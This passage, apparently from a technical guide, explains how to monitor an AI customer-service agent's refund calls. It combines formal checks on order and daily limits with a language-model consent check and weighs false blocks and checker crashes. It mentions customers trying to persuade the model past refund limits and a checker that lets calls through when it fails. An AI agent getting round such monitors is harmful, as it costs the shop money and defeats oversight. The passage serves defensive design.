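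For the $40 refund, a formal monitor could verify that the agent looked up the order, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the customer's total for the day stays within $100. If any of these checks fails, the software can block the call without running the language model. Otherwise, the model receives the agent's latest offer and the messages after it, and determines only whether the customer accepted a $40 refund to the card. The software records the answer as an event tied to this call, and the formal monitor makes the final decision.

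With this arrangement, a customer can't get past the refund limit by persuading the model, because the model's answers can't change the total. The consent check is still unreliable, since the model can mistake a question for agreement.

A developer could also have the language model compare each call with the full written policy, to catch requirements that nobody turned into a formula. But then either monitor could block a legitimate call. If each wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate calls, independently of the other, together they would block almost 10%. Sending the disputed calls to a person would avoid some of those refusals, provided there are few enough to read carefully.

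The software also needs a rule for when the checker crashes or returns no usable answer. PolicyGuide and Policy-Guard (Hashemi Rad and colleagues) let the agent continue, which keeps the service running but removes the checker's protection. Blocking the call is safer for a refund or a deletion. For a small, easily reversed change, such as a corrected delivery note, the formal checks alone may be enough until the model is available again.
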